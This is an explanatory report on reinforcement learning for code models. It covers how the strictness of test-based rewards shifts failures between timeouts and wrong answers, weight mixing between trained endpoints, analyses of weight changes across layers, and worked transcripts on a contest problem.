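The untrained model kept roughly to its budget, but most of its answers were wrong. Training for correctness alone removed nearly all the wrong answers and replaced many of them with no answer. A Countdown solution is easy to check, so the model could presumably keep searching until it found one that worked. When the trained model did answer, it took 4.3 times its budget on average.

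Singh did not enforce the budget, so late answers still counted as correct and the 55% is higher than the model would score under a real deadline. None of the rewards produced a model that was both accurate and on time. However, each setting had only one training run, and the run that rewarded only correctness was longer than most of the others. Singh warns that chance probably decided the outcome of one run with a related reward.

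Coding agents work under time limits, and both their reasoning and the programs they run use up that time. Zhou and colleagues evaluated agents with Harbor, the software that also runs the benchmark Terminal-Bench. They allowed 600 seconds for each terminal task and 3,000 seconds for each task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In Zheng and colleagues' agentic setting, a terminal session ends after 120 seconds. If an agent tested the all-pairs program in Python on 200,000 numbers, at ten million steps a second, the test would take more than an hour. Under any of these limits, the agent would run out of time before it could submit a better program.

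Stump and colleagues saw something like this in mathematics. When they let models execute code in early runs, the models tried brute-force computations that ran out of time, and they generally did worse than without code. By September 2026, the effect had reversed for at least one model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 questions with code execution and 68 without it, because without code it used up its token budget on repeated web searches.

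## How the strictness of the reward moves a model along the trade-off

The size of the tests that count towards the reward in training is one of many possible reasons that one model writes slower programs than another, and Zheng and colleagues isolated its effect.

### Six rewards from one set of tests

They measure the size of a test by the length of its input in characters. For a program y, the reward is

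R_k(y) = 1 if y passes every test whose input has at most 10^k characters, and R_k(y) = 0 otherwise.

The experiments use six rewards, R_k for k = 2 to 6 and R_∞, which counts every test. R_2 is the loosest because it ignores every input longer than 100 characters. R_∞ is the strictest and the usual reward for passing all tests.

The smallest-difference problem shows what each reward accepts. Suppose each number takes ten characters, including the space after it, and the time limit is two seconds. The table gives the time the all-pairs program needs for the largest input that each reward counts.

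| Reward | Largest input counted | Steps | In Python | In a compiled language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_2 | 10 numbers | 100 | Passes at once | Passes at once |
| R_3 | 100 numbers | 10^4 | 0.001 s, passes | Passes at once |
| R_4 | 1,000 numbers | 10^6 | 0.1 s, passes | 0.01 s or less, passes |
| R_5 | 10,000 numbers | 10^8 | 10 s, fails | 0.1 to 1 s, passes |
| R_6 | 100,000 numbers | 10^10 | 17 minutes, fails | 10 to 100 s, fails |
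| R_∞ | 200,000 numbers | 4 × 10^10 | Over an hour, fails | 40 to 400 s, fails |

The sorting program passes under all six rewards. The all-pairs program, written in Python, scores 1 under the three loosest rewards and 0 under the other three.

Character count is a rough measure of how demanding a test is, and Zheng and colleagues call the thresholds a coarse proxy. If a problem asks how many primes there are below N, the input is a single number, and even N = 10^12 takes only 13 characters. All six rewards then include the largest tests, so they all give a program the same score. Such problems probably reduce the measured differences between the rewards.

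They ran all six rewards in four settings: pure reasoning with the 7-billion-parameter model, and pure reasoning, tool use and agentic coding with the 32-billion-parameter model. The 24 runs took about 123,000 GPU hours. Within each setting, all six runs started from the same weights. CWM-SFT did not use the tools reliably, so for the tool-use setting the researchers first gave it two rounds of reinforcement learning, each followed by fine-tuning, and started all six runs from the result.

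They then tested every model on LiveCodeBench with all of the benchmark's tests, whichever reward they had used to train it.

### Fewer timeouts and more wrong answers

To see how much of the difference was due to chance, Zheng and colleagues repeated the pure-reasoning runs for three of the rewards, using three random seeds each. The table shows the results for R_3 and R_∞ with the 32-billion-parameter model on hard problems after 6,000 steps. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, and the last row is 100% minus the other rows.

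| Verdict | R_3 (loose) | R_∞ (strict) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | −8.6 points |
| Wrong answer | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 | +11.5 points |
| Correct or format error | 45.2% | 42.3% | −2.9 points |

The strict reward halved the timeouts, but it also led to many more wrong answers. Both differences are more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations. (The paper describes the R_3 runs as having "stricter filtering" because they filter out more tests, but R_3 is the looser reward.)

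The solve rates from these runs, 61.7% and 61.6%, must describe the full benchmark, although their caption refers to hard problems. They can't be for hard problems alone, since 17.3, 37.5 and 61.7 add up to 116.5. In another experiment in the same paper, the 32-billion-parameter baseline succeeds on 29.2% of attempts at hard problems and 61.5% of attempts on the full benchmark.

Part of the rise in wrong answers is arithmetic, because the verdicts add up to 100%. The more informative findings are that the solve rate stayed flat even though the reward changed a great deal, and that the shift between timeouts and wrong answers was large.

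The last row of the table limits how far the solve rate on hard problems can have moved. If format errors didn't change, the strictly trained models' solve rate was about 3 percentage points lower. That is less than the spread in their wrong answers, so it may be chance. But format errors could have changed too. If the strictly trained models solve about 29% of attempts at hard problems, format errors make up another 13%, enough for a change in them to hide a small gain or loss in the solve rate.

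Single runs with each of the six rewards show what happens between the extremes. The timeout counts come from the programs that Zheng and colleagues later re-ran with more time.

| Reward | Pure reasoning | Tool use | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_2 | 153 | 140 | 139 |
| R_3 | 167 | 139 | 131 |
| R_4 | 157 | 126 | 114 |
| R_5 | 158 | 109 | 89 |
| R_6 | 124 | 99 | 80 |
| R_∞ | 104 | 89 | 69 |

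With tool use and in agentic coding, each stricter reward led to fewer timeouts. In pure reasoning, the number of timeouts hardly changed until the reward counted inputs of more than 100,000 characters, and then it fell by a third. The small differences among the first four pure-reasoning models are probably noise. The standard deviation for the loose reward is 1.3 points, or about 16 of the 1,230 attempts (ten at each of 123 hard problems).

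The columns can't be compared directly because the models made only five attempts per problem in agentic coding. The 139 timeouts there are about 23% of attempts, while the 153 timeouts in pure reasoning are about 12%.

The differences developed during training. At step 400, the six 32-billion-parameter models had nearly the same mix of failures. By step 3,600, they had spread out in order of the strictness of their rewards, and by step 6,400 the gaps were wider. The models had changed little by step 400 because the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, had only just reached its full value. Their similarity at that point confirms that the rewards drove them apart.

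### Moving along the frontier or off it

If we plot each checkpoint's wrong answers on the horizontal axis and its timeouts on the vertical axis, the checkpoints trained with different rewards lie close to one downward-sloping curve, which Zheng and colleagues call the correctness-efficiency frontier.

On this plot, a model can move along the curve, so that one failure becomes rarer and the other more common, or off the curve towards the corner where both are zero. If format errors stay the same, only a move towards that corner raises the solve rate by much.

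Averaged over three seeds, models trained with the loose reward give wrong answers on 37.5% of attempts and time out on 17.3%. With the strict reward, they give wrong answers on 49.0% and time out on 8.7%, a gain of about 1.3 wrong answers for each timeout lost. If the strict reward had removed the same timeouts without adding wrong answers, the models would have solved 8.6 percentage points more of their attempts than with the loose reward, assuming the same share of format errors.

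The "frontier" curve shows only where these particular runs ended up, not a limit that no model can pass. Zheng and colleagues note that longer training can still move the curve towards fewer failures of both kinds.

### What happens on individual problems

Average rates of timeouts and wrong answers don't show whether the strict reward replaced slow programs with wrong ones on the same problems. It could also have produced the same averages by turning timeouts into solutions on some problems and solutions into wrong answers on others.

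Zheng and colleagues therefore compared verdicts problem by problem for the R_2 and R_∞ models after 7,200 steps. Of the R_2 model's timeouts on hard problems, 43.7% became wrong answers with the R_∞ model. When they similarly compared every pair of rewards at step 3,600, the most common changes of verdict were between timeouts and wrong answers. They conclude that the trade-off occurs on individual problems.

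The 43.7% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. About 49% of the strict model's attempts at hard problems are wrong answers, so about 49% of the loose model's timeouts would coincide with a wrong answer from the strict model even if the two models' verdicts were unrelated. Comparing two seeds trained with the same reward would show how often verdicts change by chance.

The figure shows that at most 56% of the loose model's timeouts became solutions under the stricter reward. The true share may be lower, because the 56% also includes problems that still timed out or ended in format errors.

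### Where the trade-off appears

The rise in wrong answers depends on how difficult the problems are for the model. It shows up on hard problems with the 32-billion-parameter model, and already on medium ones with the 7-billion-parameter model. In comparable runs, the smaller model succeeded in about 14% of its attempts at hard problems, roughly half the larger model's rate, and in 46% of its attempts on the full benchmark, roughly three quarters of the larger model's rate. The runs with three seeds show the same pattern for the smaller model on hard problems too.

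The definitions of the rewards suggest a reason. Two rewards can give different scores only to a program that passes the smaller tests and fails a larger one. On an easy problem, the model usually finds a fast method, so it rarely writes such a program. On a problem far beyond its ability, its programs fail even the small tests, so the whole group scores 0 under every reward. The choice of reward therefore matters most on problems where the model can find a correct method but can't reliably find a fast one.

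### Evidence from other training sets

The same effect should appear between training sets whose tests differ in size. Zheng and colleagues compared CodeContestsPlus with its predecessor, DeepMind's CodeContests, which has about 101 tests per problem instead of 25 but few large inputs. After training on the older set, 28.9% of attempts at hard problems timed out, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContestsPlus. Having four times as many tests did not make up for their small size. (The 15.8% is well above the 8.7% from the three-seed runs, so the two comparisons probably used different models or stages of training.)

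However, the sets also differ in the quality of their tests. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in the older set and found that only 67.1% were within the bounds in the problem statement. The older set also cannot recognise more than one right answer to the same question. On more than 4,000 problems, its tests rejected at least nine in ten of the correct programs submitted by people. A model would almost never earn a reward on these problems, so it would learn almost nothing from them. The 13-point gap therefore reflects both small inputs and faulty tests.

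Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the same problems with each set's tests. On the same period of LiveCodeBench, the newer tests raised the solve rate from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems, but only from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They did not count timeouts and wrong answers separately, but their result also suggests that better tests do little for the solve rate on hard problems, even when the tests correct many faults besides small inputs.

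*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) also found signs of the trade-off with a different reward, which measures how fast a program runs. Inputs that separated fast programs from slow ones more clearly led to faster programs, at some risk to correctness. Training with GRPO sped programs up sooner, but correctness dropped noticeably later in the run. RLOO, a related method that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, preserved correctness better.

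The trade-off can occur even without that division. Zheng and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, whose credits for a group of 16 are exactly 15/16 of RLOO's, and their models had more wrong answers when the reward was strict.

### Why a stricter reward does not simply help

There is a natural argument that the strict reward should only help:

1. A program that passes all the tests also passes the small ones. The rewards are therefore nested: R_∞(y) ≤ R_6(y) ≤ … ≤ R_2(y) for every program y.
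2. The benchmark counts only programs that pass all of its tests. The extra programs that a loose reward accepts are too slow, so they should count as failures.
3. Training makes rewarded programs more probable.
4. A model trained with the strict reward should therefore solve more problems, with fewer timeouts and no more wrong answers.

The first statement is true by definition. But the last one doesn't follow from the others, even if training works perfectly.

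A standard formula describes the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It multiplies each program's starting probability by e^(R(y)/β), where R(y) is the program's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Zheng and colleagues use this formula to analyse partial credit, although their own training has no such penalty. The formula also shows what to expect from loose and strict rewards.

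Suppose 20% of a starting model's programs for some problem are right and fast, 20% are right but slow, and 60% are wrong. Suppose also that β is set so that the formula triples the weight of a rewarded program. For simplicity, assume small tests catch every wrong program.

| Programs | At the start | After loose reward | After strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fast | 20% | 33% | 43% |
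| Right but slow | 20% | 33% | 14% |
| Wrong | 60% | 33% | 43% |

Both rewards reduce wrong answers, but the loose one reduces them more because it raises the probability of correct but slow programs, and some of that probability comes from wrong programs. So we should expect a model trained with the strict reward to give more wrong answers than one trained with the loose reward.

The calculation also predicts that the strictly trained model has a solve rate 10 points higher, but the solve rate stayed flat. This is the main result that needs explaining.

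Unlike in the ideal case, the model learns only from the attempts it happens to make. Zheng and colleagues think this is probably why nested rewards don't produce nested models, in which each model trained with a stricter reward would do at least as well as those trained with looser ones. Training strengthens whichever kinds of solution happen to earn rewards, and these differ between loose and strict rewards.

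In a group of 16 attempts at a hard problem, one might be fast and right, seven slow and right, and eight fast and wrong. Eight attempts pass under the loose reward, for an average reward of 0.5, but only the fast and right one passes under the strict reward, for an average of 0.0625.

| Attempts | Loose: credit each | Loose: total | Strict: credit each | Strict: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fast and right | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.94 | +0.94 |
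| 7 slow and right | +0.50 | +3.50 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| 8 fast and wrong | −0.50 | −4.00 | −0.06 | −0.50 |

The total penalty on wrong answers is eight times as large under the loose reward as under the strict one. The strict reward gives a slow program that computes the right answer the same credit as a wrong one. It also produces more silent groups, from which the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of being fast and right, 36% of groups will have no attempt that passes under the strict reward. Silent groups would be extremely rare under the loose reward.

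Groups that mix different kinds of failure seem to be common. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every program in a model's group had failed, and had DeepSeek-R1 compare each program with a correct one. For 318 of the problems, some programs in the group needed only a small fix and others were wrong in their basic approach, for example because they were too slow.

Rewarding the one successful attempt may also make the fast, wrong programs more likely if they began with the same search for a quick algorithm. The model would then try fast algorithms more often without getting much better at making them work. Timeouts would fall, wrong answers would rise, and the solve rate would hardly change.

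The benchmark may also explain the flat solve rate, because LiveCodeBench probably counts some slow programs as correct. A model trained with the strict reward would write fewer of these programs, so it would lose some solutions on the benchmark while gaining others. Its solve rate could then stay flat even though the model had improved. If so, the strictly trained model should score higher than the others when they are all graded on larger tests.

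Zheng and colleagues tested several other explanations. The repeated runs make chance unlikely. When they re-ran the slow programs with more time, they found too few hidden bugs to account for the shift. They also gave partial credit for passing the smaller tests, so that a slow, right program scored higher than a wrong one. The resulting models stayed on the same curve, so scoring the two failures equally can't be the whole explanation. Giving the model its failed program and a summary of the test results reduced both failures in one setting, but the gains were smaller and less consistent in others.

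None of these experiments measured whether strict training makes a model try fast algorithms more often without making those attempts more successful. Someone could check by sorting each model's programs by algorithm and comparing how often the fast ones are correct.

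## Mixing the weights of two endpoints

Zheng and colleagues mixed the weights of two endpoints they already had and got more models on the same frontier without further training.

Let θ_low be the full list of weights of the loosely trained endpoint and θ_high that of the strictly trained one. The mixed model is

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_low + αθ_high,

where α is a number the experimenter chooses. With α = 0 the result is the loosely trained model, and with α = 1 it is the strictly trained one. Values in between give interpolation, and values below 0 or above 1 give extrapolation. The formula applies to each weight separately. Suppose that some weight is 0.0200 in the loosely trained model and 0.0204 in the strictly trained one.

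| α | Calculation | Mixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.0200 + 0.5 × 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| 2 | −1 × 0.0200 + 2 × 0.0204 | 0.0208 |
| −1 | 2 × 0.0200 − 1 × 0.0204 | 0.0196 |

At α = 2, the weight is past its strictly trained value by the full gap between the endpoints. A gap of 0.0004 is plausible because the optimiser usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With the learning rate of 1.4 × 10^−7 used here, 8,000 steps can move a weight by roughly 0.001 at most.

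Both endpoints started from the same weights, θ_0. If d_low and d_high are the changes that the two runs made, the formula becomes

θ_α = θ_0 + (1 − α)d_low + αd_high.

If both runs changed a weight by the same amount, the mixed model has that change in full for any α, because (1 − α) and α add up to 1. Mixing therefore keeps the changes the runs share and scales only those that differ.

### What happens to each kind of failure

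With tool use, wrong answers gradually replace timeouts as α goes from 0 to 1, and the solve rate hardly changes. The mixed models lie on the same frontier as the separately trained models, so two training runs are enough to draw a curve that previously took six.

The same trade continues past both endpoints. Above α = 1, the models time out less and give more wrong answers than the strictly trained model. Below α = 0, they time out more and give fewer wrong answers than the loosely trained model. The solve rate stays nearly flat from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5.

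Zheng and colleagues extended the mix to α = −2 and α = 3. Timeouts still trade off against wrong answers at these values, but the solve rate drops because format errors rise sharply. Most of these errors are answers cut off at the token limit.

Although the weights change linearly with α, the number of timeouts can't keep falling at a constant rate. The loosest tool-use model had 140 timeouts and the strictest had 89. If each unit of α always removed 51, there would be about 64 timeouts at α = 1.5 but −13 at α = 3, so the decline has to slow down at some point.

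The pattern also appears in the other settings. It continues most cleanly past the endpoints in agentic coding. In pure reasoning, the points scatter more, and the models get worse sooner as α becomes more extreme. The 7-billion-parameter model has a narrower stable range, especially on the loose side, where format errors dominate below α = −1. Format errors also start earlier on hard problems than on medium ones.

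The token limit may account for part of this, since it was about half as high for both sizes of pure-reasoning model as in the other two settings. If extreme mixing makes a model reason for too long, a lower limit would leave more of its attempts unfinished. Testing the same mixed models with a higher limit would show how much of the difference is due to the limit.

### Why a straight line through the weights can work

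A language model is far from linear, so there is no general reason for the average of two models to behave like a compromise between them. It can do so if the two are close enough that the logarithm of each program's probability changes roughly in proportion to the weights. Zheng and colleagues mention this kind of approximation when they compare mixing weights with mixing rewards. If it holds, the probability of a program y in the mixed model is

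p_α(y) ∝ p_low(y)^(1 − α) × p_high(y)^α,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In this example, a model can write only three programs for a problem. One is right and fast, one is right but slow, and one is wrong. The loosely trained model writes them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, and the strictly trained model 30%, 15% and 55%. At α = 2, the formula squares the strict probability and divides by the loose one, which gives 0.30, 0.075 and 0.756. Dividing each by their sum, 1.131, gives the last row of the table.

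| α | Correct | Timeout | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25.2% | 50.4% | 24.4% |
| −0.5 | 28.2% | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| 0 (loose) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.6% | 21.6% | 47.8% |
| 1 (strict) | 30.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 28.5% | 10.1% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 6.6% | 66.9% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is much like the real one. Between α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, timeouts fall by three quarters while the solve rate stays within about two and a half points. The decline in timeouts slows as α increases.

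The calculation does not predict the breakdown. If both endpoints leave 1% of their answers unfinished, it predicts a rate of roughly 1% at moderate values of α and a lower rate at more extreme values. The surge in unfinished answers probably means the models have left the range where the approximation holds.

Random drift may also contribute to the breakdown. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds end at different weights, so some of the difference between endpoints is unrelated to the reward. If each run has independent drift of equal size, the mixed model's drift is √((1 − α)² + α²) times as large. Averaging the two models at α = 0.5 reduces the drift to 0.7 times its size in each run, while extrapolating increases it to 1.6 times at α = −0.5 or 1.5 and 3.6 times at α = −2 or 3. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because this factor is the same on both sides, yet the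 smaller model breaks down sooner on the loose side.

### Earlier work on mixing weights

Work on image-recognition networks in 2020 showed that when two networks are trained from the same initial weights, performance often stays good along the straight line between their trained weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023) used this kind of structure to edit models. It subtracts a model's starting weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to a model strengthens the skill learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting it weakens that skill.

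*Rewarded Soups* (2023) is the closest precedent for the interpolation result. It mixes the weights of models trained with explicitly different rewards and gets a range of compromises between the goals. *WARP* (2024) builds weight averaging into reinforcement learning. It averages the weights of models from separate runs, moves the result part of the way back towards the starting weights, and can repeat the process from there.

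ExPO (2025) extrapolates from two checkpoints of a single model's training. It takes the change in weights from the earlier checkpoint to the later one and continues in the same direction.

| Method | Mixed weights | What the line joins |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | θ_0 + λ(θ_trained − θ_0) | A starting model and its fine-tuned version |
| Rewarded soups | (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ from 0 to 1 | Two models trained with different rewards |
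| ExPO | θ_t + λ(θ_t − θ_0) | An earlier and a later stage of one model |
| Zheng and colleagues | (1 − α)θ_low + αθ_high, with any α | Two endpoints of reinforcement learning |

ExPO scales up everything that training changed, so it can produce a better model if training was heading in a good direction. Extrapolating between two endpoints scales up only their differences and leaves the changes they share as they were. As expected, this affected how the model failed more than how often it failed.

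The rewards also differ from those in rewarded soups. Someone who trains one model to be helpful and another to be brief expects a compromise. The loose and strict rewards are nested, so the trade-off between their endpoints was an experimental finding, not part of the design.

### A pair trained for one attempt and for eight

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the method works for models that differ in training objective rather than test size. Starting from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, they trained one model with ordinary GRPO, which favours pass@1, and another to maximise pass@8. They mixed the two with α from −0.5 to 1.5 and drew 200 programs from each mixed model for each of 454 LiveCodeBench problems.

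The mixed models again fell on a smooth curve between the endpoints, this time when plotting pass@1 against pass@100. The gap between these two scores, which measures how much a model gains from being allowed many attempts, was largest for the mixed models.

Extrapolating beyond the endpoints helped little. Both scores got worse at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, although the larger tool-use model had kept a stable solve rate over this range. Extrapolated models closer to the endpoints still worked, and one at α = −0.2 was slightly useful as part of a group.

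Five mixed models with 200 attempts each together solved more problems than either endpoint did with 1,000 attempts. The gain was 3.5% on all problems and 5.4% on hard ones. Most of the gain came from interpolation. Adding the α = −0.2 model to the group raised the result on hard problems by only about 0.5%. That model solved seven hard problems that no interpolated model solved, but the interpolated models solved six hard and six medium problems that it did not.

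This pair is a less controlled test than the loose and strict endpoints, because the two models differ in how far they had been trained as well as in their objective. Some of the difference between them may therefore be general learning that the less-trained model lacks. Extrapolating past that model would remove more of this learning and lower both scores. The smaller model's narrow stable range could also explain the result, so the experiment doesn't show that extrapolation works only for test size.

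### Where in the network the difference lies

The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, which process the text one after another, each with several large weight matrices. Zheng and colleagues subtracted the loose endpoint's matrices from the strict endpoint's and measured how complicated the differences were.

They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The square of a singular value is the amount that pattern contributes to the total squared change. A matrix's rank is the number of patterns needed to describe it completely. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row.

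The differences between the endpoints are spread across many patterns, though not evenly. In each layer, the ten strongest patterns account for only 10% to 19% of the squared change, and even the strongest fifth accounts for no more than 80% in any type of matrix. By comparison, the top ten would account for just 0.2% in a matrix with 5,000 equally strong patterns.

The change is also spread evenly over the depth of the network. If all 64 layers changed equally, each would account for 1.56% of the total. The first two layers change much less than this, layers 24 to 36 (counting from 0) slightly more, and the rest are close to the average.

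How much a layer changed was a poor guide to its effect. Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models that took some layers from one endpoint and the rest from the other, then counted failures on hard problems.

| Layers exchanged | Share of the network | Effect on timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 25% | Almost none |
| 48 to 63 | 25% | Almost none |
| 24 to 31 | 12.5% | About half of the gap between the endpoints |
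| 16 to 47 | 50% | The whole gap, or slightly more |

Exchanging the first or last quarter of the layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six. The hybrids solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of attempts, close to the tool-use models' usual rate on hard problems. If they were tool-use models, the endpoints probably differed by around 50 timeouts. All the hybrids stayed on the same frontier, so exchanging layers, like mixing weights, replaced timeouts with wrong answers or the reverse.

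The outer layers changed about as much as the middle ones, so most of their change must either have no effect on this trade-off or affect something that the failure counts don't measure. The experiment doesn't show what the middle layers compute, but they might affect which algorithm the model considers or how readily it rejects a slow one. Zheng and colleagues suggest repeating the training with some layers frozen, or with low-rank updates, to see whether the same trade-off can be confined to a small part of the network.

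### Whether training follows a simple path

Other research describes the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights as simple. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved the weights of three small Qwen models after each of 500 training steps on maths problems. They found that one fixed pattern of change in each weight matrix accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and that the size of this change grew almost linearly with the number of steps.

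RELEX uses this regularity to skip most of the training. It finds the main pattern from an early part of the run, fits a line to its growth, and predicts the weights at a later step. Using 15% to 20% of the training, the predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on a maths benchmark, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training.

RELEX also fails when it extrapolates too far. For the largest model, a prediction of step 1,000 from the first 125 steps scored 85.6%, but one from the first 50 scored 22.7%, far below the untrained model's 73.9%. The best number of early steps varied by model. Wei and colleagues think keeping only the main pattern helps by removing random noise that extrapolation would otherwise magnify.

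Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the makers of CodeContestsPlus) followed individual weights instead in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, first circulated as *Not All Steps Are Informative*. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over training and computed R², the share of the variation that the line explains. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. With supervised fine-tuning from the same model, R² centred on about 0.4. The result held for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and for several training algorithms.

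They also found that the log-probabilities of individual tokens change almost linearly during training. This supports the approximation behind the three-program example, at least within a single run.

In their control experiments, neither small updates nor the choice of optimiser explained the straight paths. They attribute the paths to the noisy reward. Since every token in an attempt gets the same credit, the details mostly cancel out over many attempts, leaving a steady push towards the features that successful attempts share. They prove that, while the weights stay close to their starting values, GRPO's update keeps pointing in nearly the same direction, towards the responses that were successful at the start.

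This suggests what the line between the loose and strict endpoints might represent. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update for a problem is proportional to the average of R(y) × g(y), where R(y) is the program's reward and g(y) is the change in weights that would make y more likely. The updates from the loose and strict rewards therefore differ by the average of

(R_low(y) − R_high(y)) × g(y).

The bracket is 1 for a program that passes the small tests but fails a larger one, and 0 otherwise. So at the start of training, the two runs differ only by a push towards such programs, most of which are presumably too slow. Moving past the loose endpoint adds more of that push, and moving past the strict endpoint removes more of it. This is consistent with the direction in which timeouts change, but it doesn't explain why the solve rate stays flat. It also leaves out the optimiser and everything that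 happens once the weights have moved far from the start.

There is also evidence against straight paths. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the main pattern of change over the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, meaning the prediction was worse than using the average of the actual values.

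Their test is harder than fitting a line to a finished run. Suppose a quantity rises from 0 to 10 over the first ten checkpoints and is then 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 at the next five, where the line predicts 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The squared errors total 20, but the squared differences from the average of 12 total only 10, so R² is 1 − 20/10 = −1. Over the whole run, the path would still look almost straight. Chen and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues', but they show that a path can look straight and still be hard to predict accurately.

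### Whether the findings conflict

A whole training run can be nearly rank one while the difference between two endpoints has a high rank, partly because "rank" refers to different things in the two cases. Wei and colleagues apply it to the path of training, not to the change in a matrix. For each training step, they write out all the changes in a matrix as one long row, then they stack the rows. The stack has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row.

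For example, suppose training adds 1 to the top-left and bottom-right weights of a two-by-two matrix at each step. If we write the total change after each of the first three steps as a row, the rows are (1, 0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0, 3). They are multiples of each other, so the path has rank one. But the total change, written as a matrix, has 3s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it has rank two, with two equal singular values. A run can therefore follow a straight path even when the change in its matrices has high rank. The line between two endpoints always has rank one in this sense, whatever the singular values of their difference are.

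Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, come closer to a real conflict because they apply singular value decomposition to the change in each matrix, as Zheng and colleagues do. They kept only the strongest pattern, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered over 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Models trained by imitation needed many more patterns. Most tests used maths and science questions, but the result roughly held for a model trained to play a simple form of poker, which won 62% of its games with one pattern and 65% with the full change.

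The changes in the code models can't be exactly rank one. If they were, the difference between two of them would have rank at most two, and its two strongest patterns would explain all of it, but the ten strongest explain less than a fifth.

However, Cai and colleagues measured how much performance a pattern recovers, not how much of the change it makes up. A pattern that accounts for 4% of the change's squared length has 20% of its length, since 0.2² = 0.04. If it is enlarged five times, it becomes as long as the whole change and might recover most of the performance, even though it was a small part of the change.

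It is also possible that nearly the same pattern dominates the change in both runs. All six rewards teach the model to write programs that pass tests, so the runs should have a lot in common. Suppose that 80% of the squared change in each run lies in a shared pattern and 20% is scattered over many others, independently in the two runs. Subtracting one endpoint from the other removes the shared pattern and leaves only the scattered parts, which don't cancel. The difference therefore has a high rank, although each run's change was close to rank one.

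Mixing the weights would then leave the shared pattern unchanged at every α, along with most of the solve rate. That would fit the flat solve rate. The singular values of each endpoint's change from the starting model could confirm it, but Zheng and colleagues report only those of the difference between the endpoints. They also don't report the difference between two runs with the same reward and different seeds, which would show how much of the scattered change is random drift.

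## What the endpoints do differently on the same problem

Measurements of the weights show where the loosely and strictly trained models differ, but not how they come to write different programs. Zheng and colleagues print transcripts from the tool-use setting in which both models, at step 3,600, make five attempts at each of two hard problems. The loosely trained model was trained with R_2, which counted only inputs of up to 100 characters, and the strictly trained model with R_∞.

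A model could call its tools up to six times before submitting. Before their training diverged, both models had learned to use the tool that times a program on a large input. In the last round of reinforcement learning before the split, a passing attempt earned 1 if the model had used that tool and 0.5 if it had used only the others. A failed attempt scored -0.2 if the model had used the timing tool and -1 if it had used no tools. Both models therefore started with the same habit of checking speed, and the later rewards could change how they responded to the timing result.

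### Falling Bars

In this problem, horizontal bars hang in a grid and fall one row at a time until something blocks them. The program must print the row where each bar comes to rest. The grid can have up to 200,000 rows, 200,000 columns and 200,000 bars. The example in the problem statement has four bars in a grid of four rows, with row 4 at the bottom.

| Bar | Starting row | Columns | Correct final row | Final row in the strict model's program |
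|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both models start with the same efficient idea. They go through the bars once, in reverse order of their numbers, and drop each one onto whatever has already landed in its columns. This places bar 3 before bar 2, although bar 2 starts below bar 3, so the two end up in each other's rows.

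The loosely trained model uses this idea for its first three tool calls. On the fourth it tries the bars in forward order, which gives a worse answer. On the fifth it replaces the single pass with a row-by-row simulation of the fall, and the output matches the example. It uses its last call to test the simulation on 200,000 bars, and the program crashes. The model guesses that its random test contained overlapping bars and submits the simulation anyway. All five of its attempts at this problem passed.

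The strictly trained model uses all six calls on the reverse-order idea. It first tries a segment tree, a data structure that can look up a result for a range of columns in a few steps. When repairs to the tree don't help, it switches to a plain list of columns, which gives the output in the table. It then changes the rule for updating the list, gets a worse answer and restores the old rule. It submits a program that has already given a wrong answer on the example. None of its five attempts passed.

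The strict model's method was close to correct. AtCoder's *F*, the contest site's official solution, uses the same rule for dropping a bar but takes the bars in order of starting row, lowest first. With that one change, the strict model's program would give 2, 4, 3, 4 on the example.

It might still have been too slow. If each of 200,000 bars spans all 200,000 columns, a plain list needs 40 billion updates. AtCoder avoids this with a segment tree, which takes about 200,000 + 200,000 × 17.6 = 3.7 million steps. So the strict model kept the overall plan but moved towards simpler, slower code when it replaced its tree with a list.

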